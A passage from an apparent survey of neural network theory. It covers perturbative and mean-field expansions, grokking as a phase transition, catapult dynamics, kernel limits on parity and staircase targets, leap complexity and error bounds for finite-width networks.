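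The method has so far solved only a narrow class of problems. For arrays with four indices, the solution covers gradient ascent, which increases the loss, but not ordinary training. But the results show that an expansion around the initial weights can describe rich training if one can sum it.

### Two competing states

None of the examples so far has a singularity at a real value of γ0. In a phase transition, by contrast, the state of the system changes abruptly at a definite value of some parameter, as water does when it freezes.

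Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, study tasks such as modular addition and connect grokking to a transition in the features a network learns. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes their theory in terms of two competing minima, one for memorizing the training data and one for the general rule. As training conditions change, the general-rule minimum becomes more stable, and the network jumps to it.

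To see what this does to a series, suppose a wide network can be in state A or state B, with probabilities proportional to e^(−N·S_A) and e^(−N·S_B). The odds of A over B are then e^(N(S_B − S_A)). If N = 1,000, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favor of A when S_B is larger than S_A by only 0.01, and about 22,000 to 1 in favor of B when S_B is smaller by the same amount. The switch from A to B approaches a jump as N grows.

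State B contributes nothing to the coefficients of an expansion in 1/N around A. Its contribution to any average is proportional to e^(−N(S_B − S_A)), which has the same form as the function e^(−1/x) in the first section, with x = 1/N, so every coefficient of its power series is zero. The series can therefore remain accurate for state A after the network has moved to B. Padé approximants of this series don't help, because they extend the description of A.

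First-order transitions also allow hysteresis, in which a system stays in its old state for a while after another state has become more stable. The outcome then depends on the path taken as well as the final settings. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel found hysteresis and mixtures of the two states in their model, but notes that the theory covers simplified two-layer networks and algorithmic tasks.

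Researchers disagree about whether this explains grokking in general. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) mentions a competing explanation, in which the network relaxes slowly, like a glass, without a phase transition. It argues that a long delay followed by a sharp improvement does not establish the type of transition. It proposes repeating the experiment at several sizes, tracking a measure of the learned representation, and checking whether a smooth change would fit equally well before testing whether the transition is first-order.

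### A symmetry that breaks

Features can also appear when training breaks a symmetry. No input direction is special in a randomly initialized network, so training on a task that depends on a few directions has to make those directions stand out.

The simplest equation with this behavior is m = tanh(ωm), where m measures how strongly the neurons favor the relevant direction and ω is the strength of the signal from the data. For ω below 1, the only solution is m = 0. Above 1, that solution becomes unstable and two others appear, with m about ±0.50 at ω = 1.1. Every coefficient in a series for m computed below the threshold is zero, so the series can't predict the nonzero solutions above it.

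Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, derive a more elaborate equation of this kind for two-layer networks trained with noise and weight decay. They replace the interactions between neurons with their average effect, an approximation they call mean-field theory (distinct from mean-field scaling). Under 1/√N scaling, the theory reduces to kernel regression at infinite width. At finite width, it predicts a threshold in the number of examples and in the noise level. Alignment with the target is zero below the threshold and rises abruptly above it, whereas in the corresponding lazy theory it rises only gradually.

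On sparse parity, a task where the label is the product of a few of the input signs, this theory roughly predicted when feature learning begins in ReLU networks of width 512. But after that point, the networks' error fell much faster than predicted.

Göring and colleagues trace the gap to a feedback loop between neurons. A neuron that starts, by chance, better aligned with the task receives larger updates, which improve its alignment further. As it reduces the training error, the other neurons receive a weaker signal, and weight decay keeps them small. This leaves a few specialized neurons among many inactive ones. Nearly all neurons had an alignment close to zero when the network was trained on 100 examples, which is below the threshold, but a small number became strongly aligned when it was trained on 1,000. A theory that treats all neurons as independent draws from one shared distribution,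 even one that depends on the data, doesn't capture most of this effect.

Their remedy gives each input coordinate its own variance in the prior and lets the data determine it. This removes a penalty proportional to the input dimension, and the new theory quantitatively matches the measured learning curves across data sizes and noise levels. The original theory was therefore right that the transition exists but wrong about its benefit. Besides finding the right state to expand around, a theory has to include the mechanism that makes that state useful.

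A finite network at nonzero noise has no sharp transition as the noise level varies. Its average output at equilibrium is an integral over finitely many weights and changes smoothly with the noise. A sharp jump appears only in an infinite limit or in an approximation such as mean-field theory. In a large network, the smooth change can still be too steep for a short series to approximate accurately.

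### Sudden learning from a smooth equation

A sudden drop in the loss does not by itself establish a phase transition, because a smooth equation can also produce one. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, obtain sudden learning from such an equation by expanding around a network whose weights are all close to zero instead of around the lazy limit.

They consider any smooth layer whose units are interchangeable, such as the neurons of a hidden layer or the heads of an attention layer. If the gradient for each unit vanishes when its own weights are zero, the lowest-order change in the output is a quadratic function of the weights:

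f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σᵢ wᵢᵀ A(x) wᵢ.

Here wᵢ contains all the weights of unit i, and the matrix A(x) depends on the architecture and the input. The change in output is nonlinear in the weights, so this approximation includes feature learning from the start. The training equations often separate into modes that grow like competing species.

For a single mode of strength k, the growth equation can take the form dm/dt = 2m(k − m). If m starts at 0.0001, a mode with k = 1 reaches half its final size at time 4.6, and a mode with k = 0.5 does so at time 8.5. If m starts at 0.00000001, the times are 9.2 and 17.7. With either starting value, the stronger mode takes 2.2 time units to rise from 10% to 90% of its final size. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the plateaus but not the rises, so the rises look more like jumps relative to the total training time. When many modes overlap, the steps merge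 into a smooth power law.

The curve is smooth for any nonzero starting value and becomes a staircase only in the limit of vanishing initial weights. This expansion neglects terms of third order in the weights, which can matter once the weights have grown. In an attention layer, the query and key matrices, which determine which positions the layer attends to, first appear at fourth order.

### Large steps and the catapult

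These results all concern continuous training or its equilibrium. Real training takes finite steps, which can cause a different kind of failure. Ringel and colleagues note that the learning rate sets only the time scale in gradient flow, but can qualitatively change training when steps are discrete. They cite the catapult example from Lewkowycz and colleagues (2020).

The two-layer linear network shows how it works. Set the target to zero and take steps of size η in the units used above. Substituting the new weights into the definitions of f and K gives the exact updates

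f → f (1 − ηK + η²γ0²f²),

K → K + ηγ0²f² (ηK − 4).

In the lazy limit γ0 is zero, so K stays fixed and each step multiplies the output by 1 − ηK. Training converges if ηK is below 2 and diverges if it is above 2.

Suppose instead that γ0 is small but not zero and ηK starts between 2 and 4. The output at first grows exponentially, as in the lazy limit. Once it reaches order 1/γ0, the terms with γ0²f² matter. Because ηK is below 4, the second update reduces K. When ηK is low enough, the output shrinks and training converges.

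For example, a network of width 10,000 under 1/√N scaling has γ0 = 0.01. If it starts with f = 1 and K = 2 and trains at a learning rate of η = 1.5, the size of its output climbs to about 57 in seven steps. The kernel falls to 0.26 on the eighth step and eventually settles near 0.15, less than a tenth of its initial value. In the lazy limit, the output would grow forever at the same learning rate.

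Making γ0 smaller delays the catapult but does not remove it. The output roughly doubles at each early step, so a γ0 ten times smaller adds only three or four steps before the kernel has to change by an amount of order one. As γ0 goes to zero, the lazy description becomes accurate for any fixed number of steps but not for the end of training, because the limits of small γ0 and long training give different results depending on which we take first. The same behavior underlies Yang and Hu's toy model, in which a network leaves the kernel regime after a time that grows with the logarithm of its width.

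### Could real networks have a small coupling?

Defenders of the first position can accept these examples and still argue that practical networks lie within the range where the series works. Roberts and Yaida point to depth-to-width ratios of about 0.01. Yaida adds that practitioners don't systematically follow either 1/√N scaling or µP, and that every scaling in the family allows feature learning if depth grows suitably with width. Yaida also doubts that one scaling will be best for every problem, and compares this to physics, which has both weakly and strongly coupled forces.

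This is a reasonable defense, since a series needs to converge only at the values where someone uses it. But the depth-to-width ratio is not the whole coupling. In the solvable example, the quantity that had to be below 1 was γ0|y|, which includes the size of the target. With P orthogonal training inputs, the label vector's length Y takes the place of |y|. For labels of ±1, Y² = P, so under 1/√N scaling

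γ0²Y² = P/N.

In this simple model, the series for the final kernel stops converging when the number of examples P exceeds the width N, however small the depth-to-width ratio L/N is. Li and Sompolinsky's exact results for linear networks also depend on P/N. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, the boundary would be 12,288 examples, though this number doesn't apply to GPT-3 itself, which is neither linear nor trained on orthogonal inputs. Still, the model shows that GPT-3's L/N of 0.008 is not enough to establish that the coupling is small.

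## Can corrections to the kernel learn what the kernel cannot learn efficiently?

An expansion can accurately describe a network that learns poorly, so what a corrected kernel can learn is a separate question from whether the expansion converges. Kernel methods need very many examples when the label depends on only a few of many inputs. If corrections kept this weakness, a theory built on them would miss much of what makes feature learning useful.

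### Why a fixed kernel pays for every product

Suppose an input consists of d signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is the product of three of them. The learner doesn't know which three. For d = 100 there are 161,700 possible triples, and the products for different triples are uncorrelated.

After training on P examples, a kernel method predicts

f(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ K(x, xⱼ), with j running from 1 to P.

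The labels affect only the coefficients cⱼ. The functions K(x, xⱼ) are the same for every triple, so the method has to approximate all 161,700 products from a single P-dimensional space of functions. Because the products are uncorrelated, the fractions of their variance that this space captures add up to at most P. On average over the triples, the kernel therefore captures at most P/161,700 of the label's variance, which is about 6% for 10,000 examples.

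This bound holds for any kernel fixed without looking at the labels. Someone who knew the triple could pick a kernel that does far better on it. But the kernel of a fully connected lazy network is rotation-invariant: it depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, so it treats all triples alike. The 6% therefore applies to each triple, on average over training sets.

There are about d^k/k! products of k inputs, so the number of examples has to grow as d^k. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) proves that when the number of examples is well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), a rotation-invariant kernel fits at most a polynomial of degree ℓ, and that kernel regression with a small or vanishing penalty reaches this limit. For d = 100, 100,000 examples are enough for degree two but not for degree three. The width N imposes a similar limit even with unlimited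 data. When N is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), a two-layer network that trains only its output weights fits degree ℓ, and the linearized network behind the NTK fits degree ℓ + 1.

These limits also apply to lazy networks themselves. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews a theorem that, under 1/√N scaling, the test error of a wide enough two-layer ReLU network stays arbitrarily close to that of its kernel throughout training. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) describes the same failure of lazy training for ridge functions, which depend only on the input's component along one direction.

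### Finding the inputs one after another

Now add two simpler terms to the label:

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

This is a staircase, in which each term contains the previous term and one new input. The extra structure barely helps the kernel. The cubic term accounts for a third of the variance, so with 10,000 examples the kernel leaves at least 31% of the total variance unexplained.

A network that learns features can use the simpler terms to find the harder one. At the start of training, the output is close to zero and the error is about y. The average push on a neuron's weight wᵢ is then proportional to the average of y φ′(w·x) xᵢ. Approximating φ′(z) by b₀ + b₁z + ½b₂z² gives the leading pushes on the three relevant weights:

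- b₀ on w₁, from the term x₁;
- b₁w₁ on w₂, from the term x₁x₂;
- b₂w₁w₂ on w₃, from the term x₁x₂x₃.

If the weights start at about 1/√d = 0.1, the pushes on w₁, w₂ and w₃ are of order 1, 0.1 and 0.01, so w₁ grows first. Once w₁ is of order 1, so is the push on w₂, and once w₂ has grown, so is the push on w₃. The push on an irrelevant input's weight stays proportional to that weight, which is small.

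For the label x₁x₂x₃ alone, all three pushes start at about 0.01, and none of the weights can grow first and strengthen the pushes on the others. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which here takes one fresh example per step, adds random noise of order one to each push. After T steps, the signal in each push adds up to 0.01T and the noise to about √T, so the signal exceeds the noise after roughly 10,000 steps, or d². For a product of k inputs, the signal per step is d^(−(k−1)/2), and the same estimate gives d^(k−1) steps.

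### The leap of a target

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turn this idea into a general measure called the leap. If the target is written as a sum of products, and the products are added one at a time in the most favorable order, the leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one product introduces. They conjecture that SGD needs about d steps for a leap of one or two, and about d^(leap − 1) steps for larger leaps. Any linear method, by contrast, needs at least a constant times d^k examples for a polynomial of degree k, whatever its leap.

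For targets of degree four with d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Target | Leap | Kernel: examples | SGD: steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d⁴ = 100,000,000 | d³ = 1,000,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 3 | d⁴ = 100,000,000 | d² = 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | d⁴ = 100,000,000 | d = 100 |

In the first row, feature learning saves only one factor of d. Most of the advantage in the last row comes from the staircase, which a kernel cannot exploit.

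The conjecture covers fully connected networks of polynomial size, with a rotation-invariant initialization and targets that depend on a fixed number of inputs. It allows exceptions for special values of the coefficients. The proof covers only two-layer networks with smooth activations and Gaussian inputs, for which the leap also counts the power of each input. The targets are single products or nested ones in which every step has a leap of at least two. The proof also simplifies training by fitting the input weights first, under a projection that keeps them bounded, and then the output weights. For staircases with a leap of one, the same group had already shown that about d steps suffice under mean-field scaling, apart from a few degenerate cases.

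Abbe and colleagues also trained both layers together, without these simplifications. Their network had 300 neurons and 100 inputs, and its target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The loss fell in four stages separated by plateaus, after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, matching the prediction from leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. There are about 4 × 10¹⁶ products of 14 inputs out of 100, so by the counting argument a kernel would need a similar number of examples to learn the last term, while the network needed about 10⁸.

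Abbe and colleagues prove that, for inputs of ±1, no method that uses the data only through noisy averages of the label times some chosen function can learn with complexity below order d^leap. SGD does not strictly belong to this class, because it uses single examples. Reusing examples may also help. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, with reuse, about d^(leap/2) examples are enough for leaps above two.

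### What higher Taylor terms gain

Bai and Lee (2019), in *Beyond Linearization*, ask what happens if a higher term of the network's Taylor expansion takes over from the linear one. For a two-layer network with fixed output weights aᵢ = ±1, let uᵢ be the movement of neuron i's input weights from their starting values wᵢ. Then

f(x) = f₀(x) + (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ φ′(wᵢ·x) (uᵢ·x) + (1/(2√N)) Σᵢ aᵢ φ″(wᵢ·x) (uᵢ·x)² + …

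Bai and Lee suppress the linear term by multiplying each uᵢ by a random sign, which leaves the squares unchanged but makes the linear terms mostly cancel. If each neuron moves by about N^(−1/4), the quadratic term is of order one and the linear term is of order N^(−1/4), which is 0.1 at a width of 10,000.

They train the network on the loss averaged over these signs, with a penalty on large movements. For smooth activations and a large enough width, they prove that every point where the loss has no slope and no direction of downward curvature is nearly as good as the best quadratic model. Noisy gradient descent, which escapes saddle points, can therefore train the network efficiently.

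When the inputs are spread about evenly over all directions, the quadratic model needs fewer examples than the NTK by a factor of about d. The clearest case is a noisy version of the label x₁x₂. An earlier theorem shows that the NTK needs at least order d² examples for it, and Bai and Lee prove that order d is enough for the quadratic model. At d = 100, these are 10,000 and 100 examples, up to constants. For other polynomials, they compare only upper bounds on the number of examples each model needs.

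The construction extends to higher orders. With suitable random multipliers in place of the signs, all terms below order q cancel on average and the term of order q dominates. The bound on the number of examples for polynomials of degree q or more falls by a factor of d^(q−1), so a target of degree k that needs d^k examples with the kernel would need d^(k−q+1). A fixed order therefore removes only a fixed number of powers of d. With d = 100 and k = 10, the quadratic model (q = 2) lowers the bound from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁸.

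In these models, the higher-order term replaces the linear one instead of slightly adjusting it, so they are not corrected kernels in the sense of Roberts and Yaida. This replacement occurs only because the random signs change how the network trains. Bai and Lee's results thus show that nonlinear terms in the Taylor series can reduce the number of training examples needed, but not that small corrections to the lazy limit do so.

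### Do small corrections help where the kernel fails?

In *A self-consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects*, Naveh and Ringel (2021) expect perturbative corrections to work well only when the lazy limit, a Gaussian process in their Bayesian setting, already approximates the network reasonably well. This is partly because corrections to a poor approximation can't be small. If a kernel captures 6% of the label's variance and the network learns the label almost perfectly, the corrections have to supply nearly the whole prediction. A truncated series could still succeed if its first correction were large and all later ones negligible, but its success would no longer be due to a small expansion parameter.

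They tested this on a linear convolutional network with one hidden layer and C channels, which applies the same weights to each of S input windows containing S numbers each. The corresponding kernel does not account for this weight sharing and needs about S² examples. The tests used 62 training examples for S = 15 and 200 for S = 30. The first-order theory in 1/C matched the trained networks when they had at least 24 channels, but its predictions quickly diverged from the measurements with fewer channels. A self-consistent equation that sums the cumulants of all orders stayed much closer, and its accuracy improved with more data. Keeping only the fourth cumulant in that equation prevented the divergence but gave poor predictions below about 25 channels.

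In Naveh and Ringel's second example, the target is the square of the input's component along an unknown direction, minus a known multiple of the input's squared length. The network's output is a sum of squares minus the same known term. Earlier research found that this network learns well from more than 2d examples, even when it is wide. The kernel needs order d² examples because it fits a general quadratic function, which has 5,050 coefficients when d = 100. It lacks the network's built-in constraint that the sum of squares can't be negative. Naveh and Ringel's self-consistent equations, solved numerically, reproduce the threshold of 2d, or 200 examples when d = 100.

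Dmitry and Lauren make a stronger claim. They write that correction terms help only when the Gaussian process performs well alone, and that they do not remove its d^k scaling, which is exponential in the degree k, on targets such as staircases. They give no proof. Their claim also differs from the expectation of Naveh and Ringel, who compare the kernel with the network rather than with the task. A kernel can approximate a network well even when neither learns the target.

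Neither claim is a theorem that holds at every order, but the counting argument gives a weaker result for each fixed order. In the lazy limit, the prediction is linear in the labels. At order 1/N it is a cubic polynomial in the labels, because one of the ddNTK terms multiplies three errors. Truncating the series at any fixed order gives a polynomial in the labels of some fixed degree m, which combines about P^m/m! functions of x. These functions again do not depend on which inputs are relevant, so P must grow at least as fast as d^(k/m) to cover the d^k/k! possible products.

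For k = m = 3 this bound is only of order d, so the counting argument doesn't rule out the first correction learning x₁x₂x₃ efficiently. It does rule out efficient learning for high degrees. In a staircase with 14 terms and d = 100, the first correction would need more than 500,000 examples to capture half the variance of the last term, whereas the number of examples SGD needs on a staircase grows only in proportion to d. A higher-order correction raises m and weakens the bound, but at any fixed order the exponent k/m still grows with the degree of the target.

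The bound applies to the truncated series, with the training settings fixed in advance. It does not cover resummed series or the models of Bai and Lee, whose fitted weights are not polynomials in the labels. It is also unknown whether a low-order correction comes close to the bound.

### Learnability at infinite and at polynomial width

If we replace the kernel limit with a different infinite-width limit, the new limit might learn things that no network of reasonable size can learn, or fail to learn things that such networks can. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) prove in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* that neither happens for Bayesian networks under mean-field scaling, if we count anything that takes at most a fixed power of d as feasible.

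The inputs are again d independent signs, and the target can be any function of them with values between −1 and 1. The network is fully connected with a fixed depth L, and its output is an average over the last hidden layer. The activation function must be bounded and non-polynomial, and it must not change arbitrarily fast. The prior on the weights is Gaussian, and the learner reweights it by e^(−Nβ × training error), where β sets how closely the network must fit the data.

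The central quantity is the reduced entropy s. If a network of width N is drawn at random from the prior, the probability that its mean squared error on the target is at most ε falls roughly as e^(−Ns) for large N, so s is roughly the negative log of this probability per neuron. It is finite for every target, because a network with about 2^d neurons can memorize all the inputs. The important question is whether s grows as a power of d or much faster.

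For a family of targets and a fixed depth, the theorem states that the following conditions are equivalent:

1. The infinitely wide Bayesian network reaches a small test error from polynomially many examples.
2. A Bayesian network of some polynomial width does so too.
3. Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with a small error.
4. The reduced entropy of the target is polynomial in d.

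The third condition is that the infinitely wide network can learn any target a small network can represent, using a feasible amount of data. The lazy limit fails this condition for parities, which are products of many inputs. Small networks can compute them, but kernel methods can't learn them from polynomially many examples.

### Cloning and subsampling

Two constructions connect small networks with infinitely wide ones.

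*Cloning* turns a small network into a wide one that computes the same function. It starts with a network of width W that computes the target, replaces each neuron with c copies, and divides the weights between hidden layers by √c. Each hidden neuron then receives c equal contributions for every one it received before. The smaller weights and the usual 1/√N scaling, with N = cW, each contribute a factor of 1/√c. Together they cancel the c copies, so every preactivation is unchanged. The output is also unchanged because it is an average over neurons.

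An exact copy has probability zero under the prior, so Vaintrob and Hänni allow a small tolerance. For each neuron, they fix only the total weight from each of the W groups of copies, together with d input weights or one output weight, which makes at most d + W + 1 numbers. All other combinations of weights stay random, and they have little effect because the copies in a group respond almost identically. The penalty per neuron under the prior is therefore polynomial in d and W however wide the network becomes, which bounds s.

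*Subsampling* replaces the infinitely wide network with a polynomial number of neurons drawn from it and aims to keep the output the same for every input. Each neuron's response is a function on all 2^d inputs, so it can vary in too many ways for ordinary sampling to be enough. The proof therefore separates the eigenvectors of each layer's kernel into active directions, whose eigenvalues exceed a cutoff λ₀, and the rest. The eigenvalues add up to at most one, so there are at most 1/λ₀ active directions. With λ₀ = 0.001, that is at most 1,000, even if there are 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.

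The small network reproduces the sampled neurons' behavior along the active directions and replaces it with fresh noise from the prior along all the others, which Vaintrob and Hänni call lazy. They prove that this replacement changes a neuron's average response to any input by at most √λ₀ times a factor that measures how strongly the data affect the lazy directions. That factor is polynomial for targets with low reduced entropy. The small network matches the infinitely wide one to within a chosen tolerance at every input. So even in the feature-learning limit, the data need to shape only a limited number of directions.

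The small networks have polynomially many parameters of limited size, so with polynomially many examples, training error and test error are close for all of them at once. A network drawn from the infinitely wide learner is close to one of these small networks, so its test error is also close to its training error.

For the converse, suppose the Bayesian learner succeeds with P examples. A network with about P neurons can memorize these examples, and cloning it shows that the penalty for fitting them is only polynomial per neuron. The learner's distribution therefore can't be too far from the prior. Since networks with low test error have substantial probability under this distribution, they can't be too rare under the prior either, so s must be polynomial.

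### How far the theorem reaches

The polynomial bounds depend strongly on depth. Each layer can amplify the errors from the layer below by a polynomial factor, so the exponents in the bounds grow in proportion to the depth L. If each layer contributed a factor of d², for example, three layers would give d⁶ and ten layers d²⁰, which are 10¹² and 10⁴⁰ at d = 100. The bounds for deep networks are therefore too large to be informative at practical sizes.

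The theorem requires a bounded activation, which excludes ReLU. It also compares infinite width with polynomial width, and defers finite widths beyond any polynomial to a companion paper. Subsampling the infinite network yields a small network that computes the same function, but a small network trained separately may solve the task by a different mechanism.

The largest gap is between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training algorithms find the Bayesian solution, and for the parity of k inputs the difference could be large. A two-layer network with about k neurons can compute this parity, so by the theorem a Bayesian network learns it from polynomially many examples, with an exponent that doesn't depend on k. But the theorem doesn't limit the computation needed to find a network that fits those examples. If the conjecture of Abbe and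 colleagues holds, SGD needs about d^(k−1) steps, which is 10¹⁸ for k = 10 and d = 100.

For gradient descent, the case for feature learning therefore rests on the results about staircases and leaps. Only part of that case relies on the mean-field limit. Abbe and colleagues point out that the mean-field flow equation stops approximating SGD after about d steps, which is enough to learn a staircase but too few for leaps above two. They prove their result directly for finite-width networks trained in discrete steps.

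## Do the feature-learning limits come with error bounds?

If the mean-field equation follows SGD for only about d steps, its accuracy depends on training time as well as the width N. It is natural to expand in 1/N around the infinite-width limit at fixed γ0. Even if the error shrinks at a known rate as N grows, the limit is useful only if the rate's constant factor is not too large.

### The solvable network at finite width

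The one-input linear network that tested the lazy series can test this limit too, because its equations hold at any width. Training leaves the quantity K² − 4γ0²f² unchanged, so the final kernel is

√(K₀² + 4γ0²y²),

apart from a random term of order 1/N under the root. Here K₀ is the kernel at the start. At infinite width K₀ is exactly 2. At finite width it is an average over N neurons, and with Gaussian starting weights it varies by about 2/√N between initializations. The relative spread of the final kernel is then

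1/(√N (1 + γ0²y²)).

For γ0 = 2 and y = 1, the series around the lazy limit diverges, but the limit at fixed γ0 gives a final kernel of 4.472. A network of width N = 10,000 typically differs from this by 0.009, or 0.2%, and quadrupling the width halves the difference. A controlled approximation can therefore describe feature learning in this network even though the truncated lazy series cannot.

The spread also shrinks as γ0 grows. A network that starts with a large kernel fits its label sooner, so its kernel has less time to grow, which partly offsets the initial difference.

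### Real neurons and ideal neurons

Most networks have no such conserved quantity, so proofs for two-layer networks use a coupling argument. This compares two groups of N neurons that start with the same random weights. The real neurons respond to the average over their own group, while the ideal neurons respond to the average over an infinitely wide network. The ideal neurons do not influence each other, so they stay independent and are, at any time, a random sample from the limiting distribution.

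Let δ(t) be the largest distance between a real neuron and its ideal twin. Two effects push the twins apart:

- An average over N independent neurons differs from the infinite average by about s/√N, for some constant s. This changes the velocities by a similar amount.
- Once the neurons are a distance δ apart, their velocities differ by up to c·δ, where c measures how sensitive the velocities are to the neurons' positions.

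Together these give

dδ/dt ≤ cδ + s/√N, and therefore δ(t) ≤ (s/(c√N)) (e^(ct) − 1).

The last step uses Grönwall's inequality to bound the total error, given that sampling adds a little error at every moment and the accumulated error grows at the rate c. The outputs of the two groups then differ by a similar amount.

*Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* turns this sketch into a theorem for SGD that uses each example once. Two further comparisons account for finite step size and for the randomness of single examples. With fixed output weights, the test loss of the network stays, with high probability, within about

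C e^(CT) [ √(log N / N) + √((D + log N) ε) ]

of the mean-field prediction up to time T. Here ε is the step size, D is the number of parameters per neuron, and C depends on how smooth and bounded the problem is. The required width does not depend on D, whereas the 2018 version of the theorem needed N to be much larger than D. The step size still has to be well below 1/D.

Training the output weights too changes the factor e^(CT) to e^(CT³), because the velocities become more sensitive as the output weights grow. Adding noise to training as well makes the bound doubly exponential in T, so it is useful only while T is small compared with log log N.

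### The width needed for a 1% error

Suppose the error is at most C e^(cT)/√N. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives

N = 10,000 · C² · e^(2cT).

Let C = c = 1. A lazy network reduces its error along a kernel eigenvector with eigenvalue λ to 1% of its initial value by time T = 4.6/λ.

| Eigenvalue λ | Training time T | Width that guarantees a 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 100 million |
| 0.1 | 46 | 10⁴⁴ |

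No computer could store the second network. For a network of width 10,000, the bound exceeds one at T = 4.6, and doubling the width delays this by only 0.35.

A bound of this kind proves that the error goes to zero as 1/√N for any fixed training time, so the mean-field limit is controlled in principle, but the bound is too large to be useful in practice. The actual error can be much smaller. In the solvable network, the final error doesn't grow with training time, and Bordelon and Pehlevan's tanh networks already agreed closely with DMFT at a width of about 500.

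### Less pessimistic bounds

The exponential arises because the argument bounds every neuron's sensitivity at all times by the largest value that any neuron reaches. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) tracks each neuron's sensitivity instead.

If a neuron's alignment α with the relevant direction grows as dα/dt = α³, it takes about 50 time units to rise from 0.1 to 1. A small error in α grows at the rate 3α², which is only 0.03 at the start and reaches 3 at the end. Over the whole path, the error grows in proportion to α³, or by a factor of 1,000. Applying the final rate throughout would give a factor of more than 10⁶⁴. Errors grow slowly while the alignment grows slowly, and Glasgow and colleagues prove a general version of this relation between a neuron's speed and its sensitivity to errors.

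Errors can still spread between neurons. One neuron might amplify an error as it escapes and transmit it to another that has yet to escape, and a long chain of these steps could again make the error grow exponentially. The theorem excludes this by requiring the average sensitivity to be at most of order 1/T, where T is the training time. It also requires the target to have a symmetry, and neurons close to their final positions to be attracted to those positions. Under these conditions, a width polynomial in T and the input dimension d is enough.

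Their main application is a target that depends on one direction and whose lowest-degree term has degree k* ≥ 4. Learning it takes a time that is a power of d, which is longer than the coupling argument above can cover. The theorem guarantees success with d^(13k*) neurons and d^(11k*) examples. These bounds are polynomial in d, but for d = 100 and k* = 4 the width is 10¹⁰⁴, so the result is no more usable than the exponential bound.

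Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, remove the time limit for networks whose loss falls fast enough. Earlier proofs for unlimited times mostly add noise to training, which makes neurons forget past errors but often makes the training time itself exponential. Glasgow and Bruna need no noise. The training errors drive all the movement of the neurons, so as the loss ℒ of the infinitely wide network falls, a neuron's sensitivity to its own position falls at least as fast as √ℒ. The total amplification is then at most

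exp( C ∫ √ℒ(t) dt ),

which is finite if the loss falls faster than 1/t².

Even then, the weights of the real and ideal neurons can drift far apart. If moving the weights one unit in some direction changes the output by only 0.01, a steady output error of 0.01 can push them a full unit in that direction before the restoring force balances it, while the output is still off by only 0.01. Glasgow and Bruna therefore bound the difference between outputs, not between weights.

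Their proof tracks this difference up to a time of order N^(1/6). After that, neither loss can increase, so both outputs stay close to the target and therefore to each other. If the loss falls as t^(−p) with p > 2, the squared difference in outputs is at most of order N^(−min(1, p/6)) at all times. Ignoring constants, a 1% error in the outputs requires 10,000 neurons for p = 6 and 100 million for p = 3.

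The constants are still large. The theorem multiplies d/N by an exponential of the smoothness constant and of the time before the loss starts to fall quickly. With p = 6 and the smallest values the theorem allows, this factor is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The proof covers smooth activations and fixed output weights, though Glasgow and Bruna expect it to extend to trained output weights. Whether the loss falls fast enough depends on the problem. It did in many of their synthetic tests when the distribution of neurons that fits the target was smooth.

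### Computing the error

These theorems bound the error. Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate its leading-order size by expanding in 1/N around the DMFT solution, where N is the network's width. The probability of a set of kernels and predictions q is proportional to e^(N·S(q)), where S has its maximum at the DMFT solution. S is approximately quadratic near the maximum, so q is approximately Gaussian with covariance Σ/N. The matrix Σ, called the propagator, is minus the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of S at the maximum.

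Two ingredients determine Σ. One is the variance κ that each kernel would have if it were a simple average over independent neurons. The other is the response of each kernel and prediction to small changes in the others. A single self-consistent number shows how they combine. Suppose q has to equal F(q), and averaging over N neurons adds noise of variance κ/N. A small deviation then equals F′ times itself plus the noise, so its variance is

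κ / (N (1 − F′)²).

With F′ = −1, feedback reduces the variance to a quarter of κ/N. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that in two-layer networks κ increases with the richness γ0, but the response of later training to earlier deviations lowers the variance by more than the increase in κ raises it. The cancellation in the solvable network is a special case of this effect.

They checked the calculation on 1,000 two-layer tanh networks of width 256, each trained on a single example. The squared deviations from DMFT fell as 1/N. The variance of the training error first rose, then fell to zero as the networks fitted the example. It peaked earlier and lower in richer networks, which have larger γ0. The variance of predictions on a test input did not fall to zero, but it was smaller when γ0 was larger.

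The agreement held at large learning rates. At these rates, the kernel of a two-layer network can grow until it oscillates around 2/η, the edge of stability, where η is the learning rate. The variance between networks of width 500 decreased during training even after they reached the edge of stability.

In four-layer linear networks, fluctuations built up from layer to layer, and stronger feature learning could raise the peak variance of the training error. But the final kernel still varied less relative to its mean in networks with stronger feature learning.

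### When there is more data

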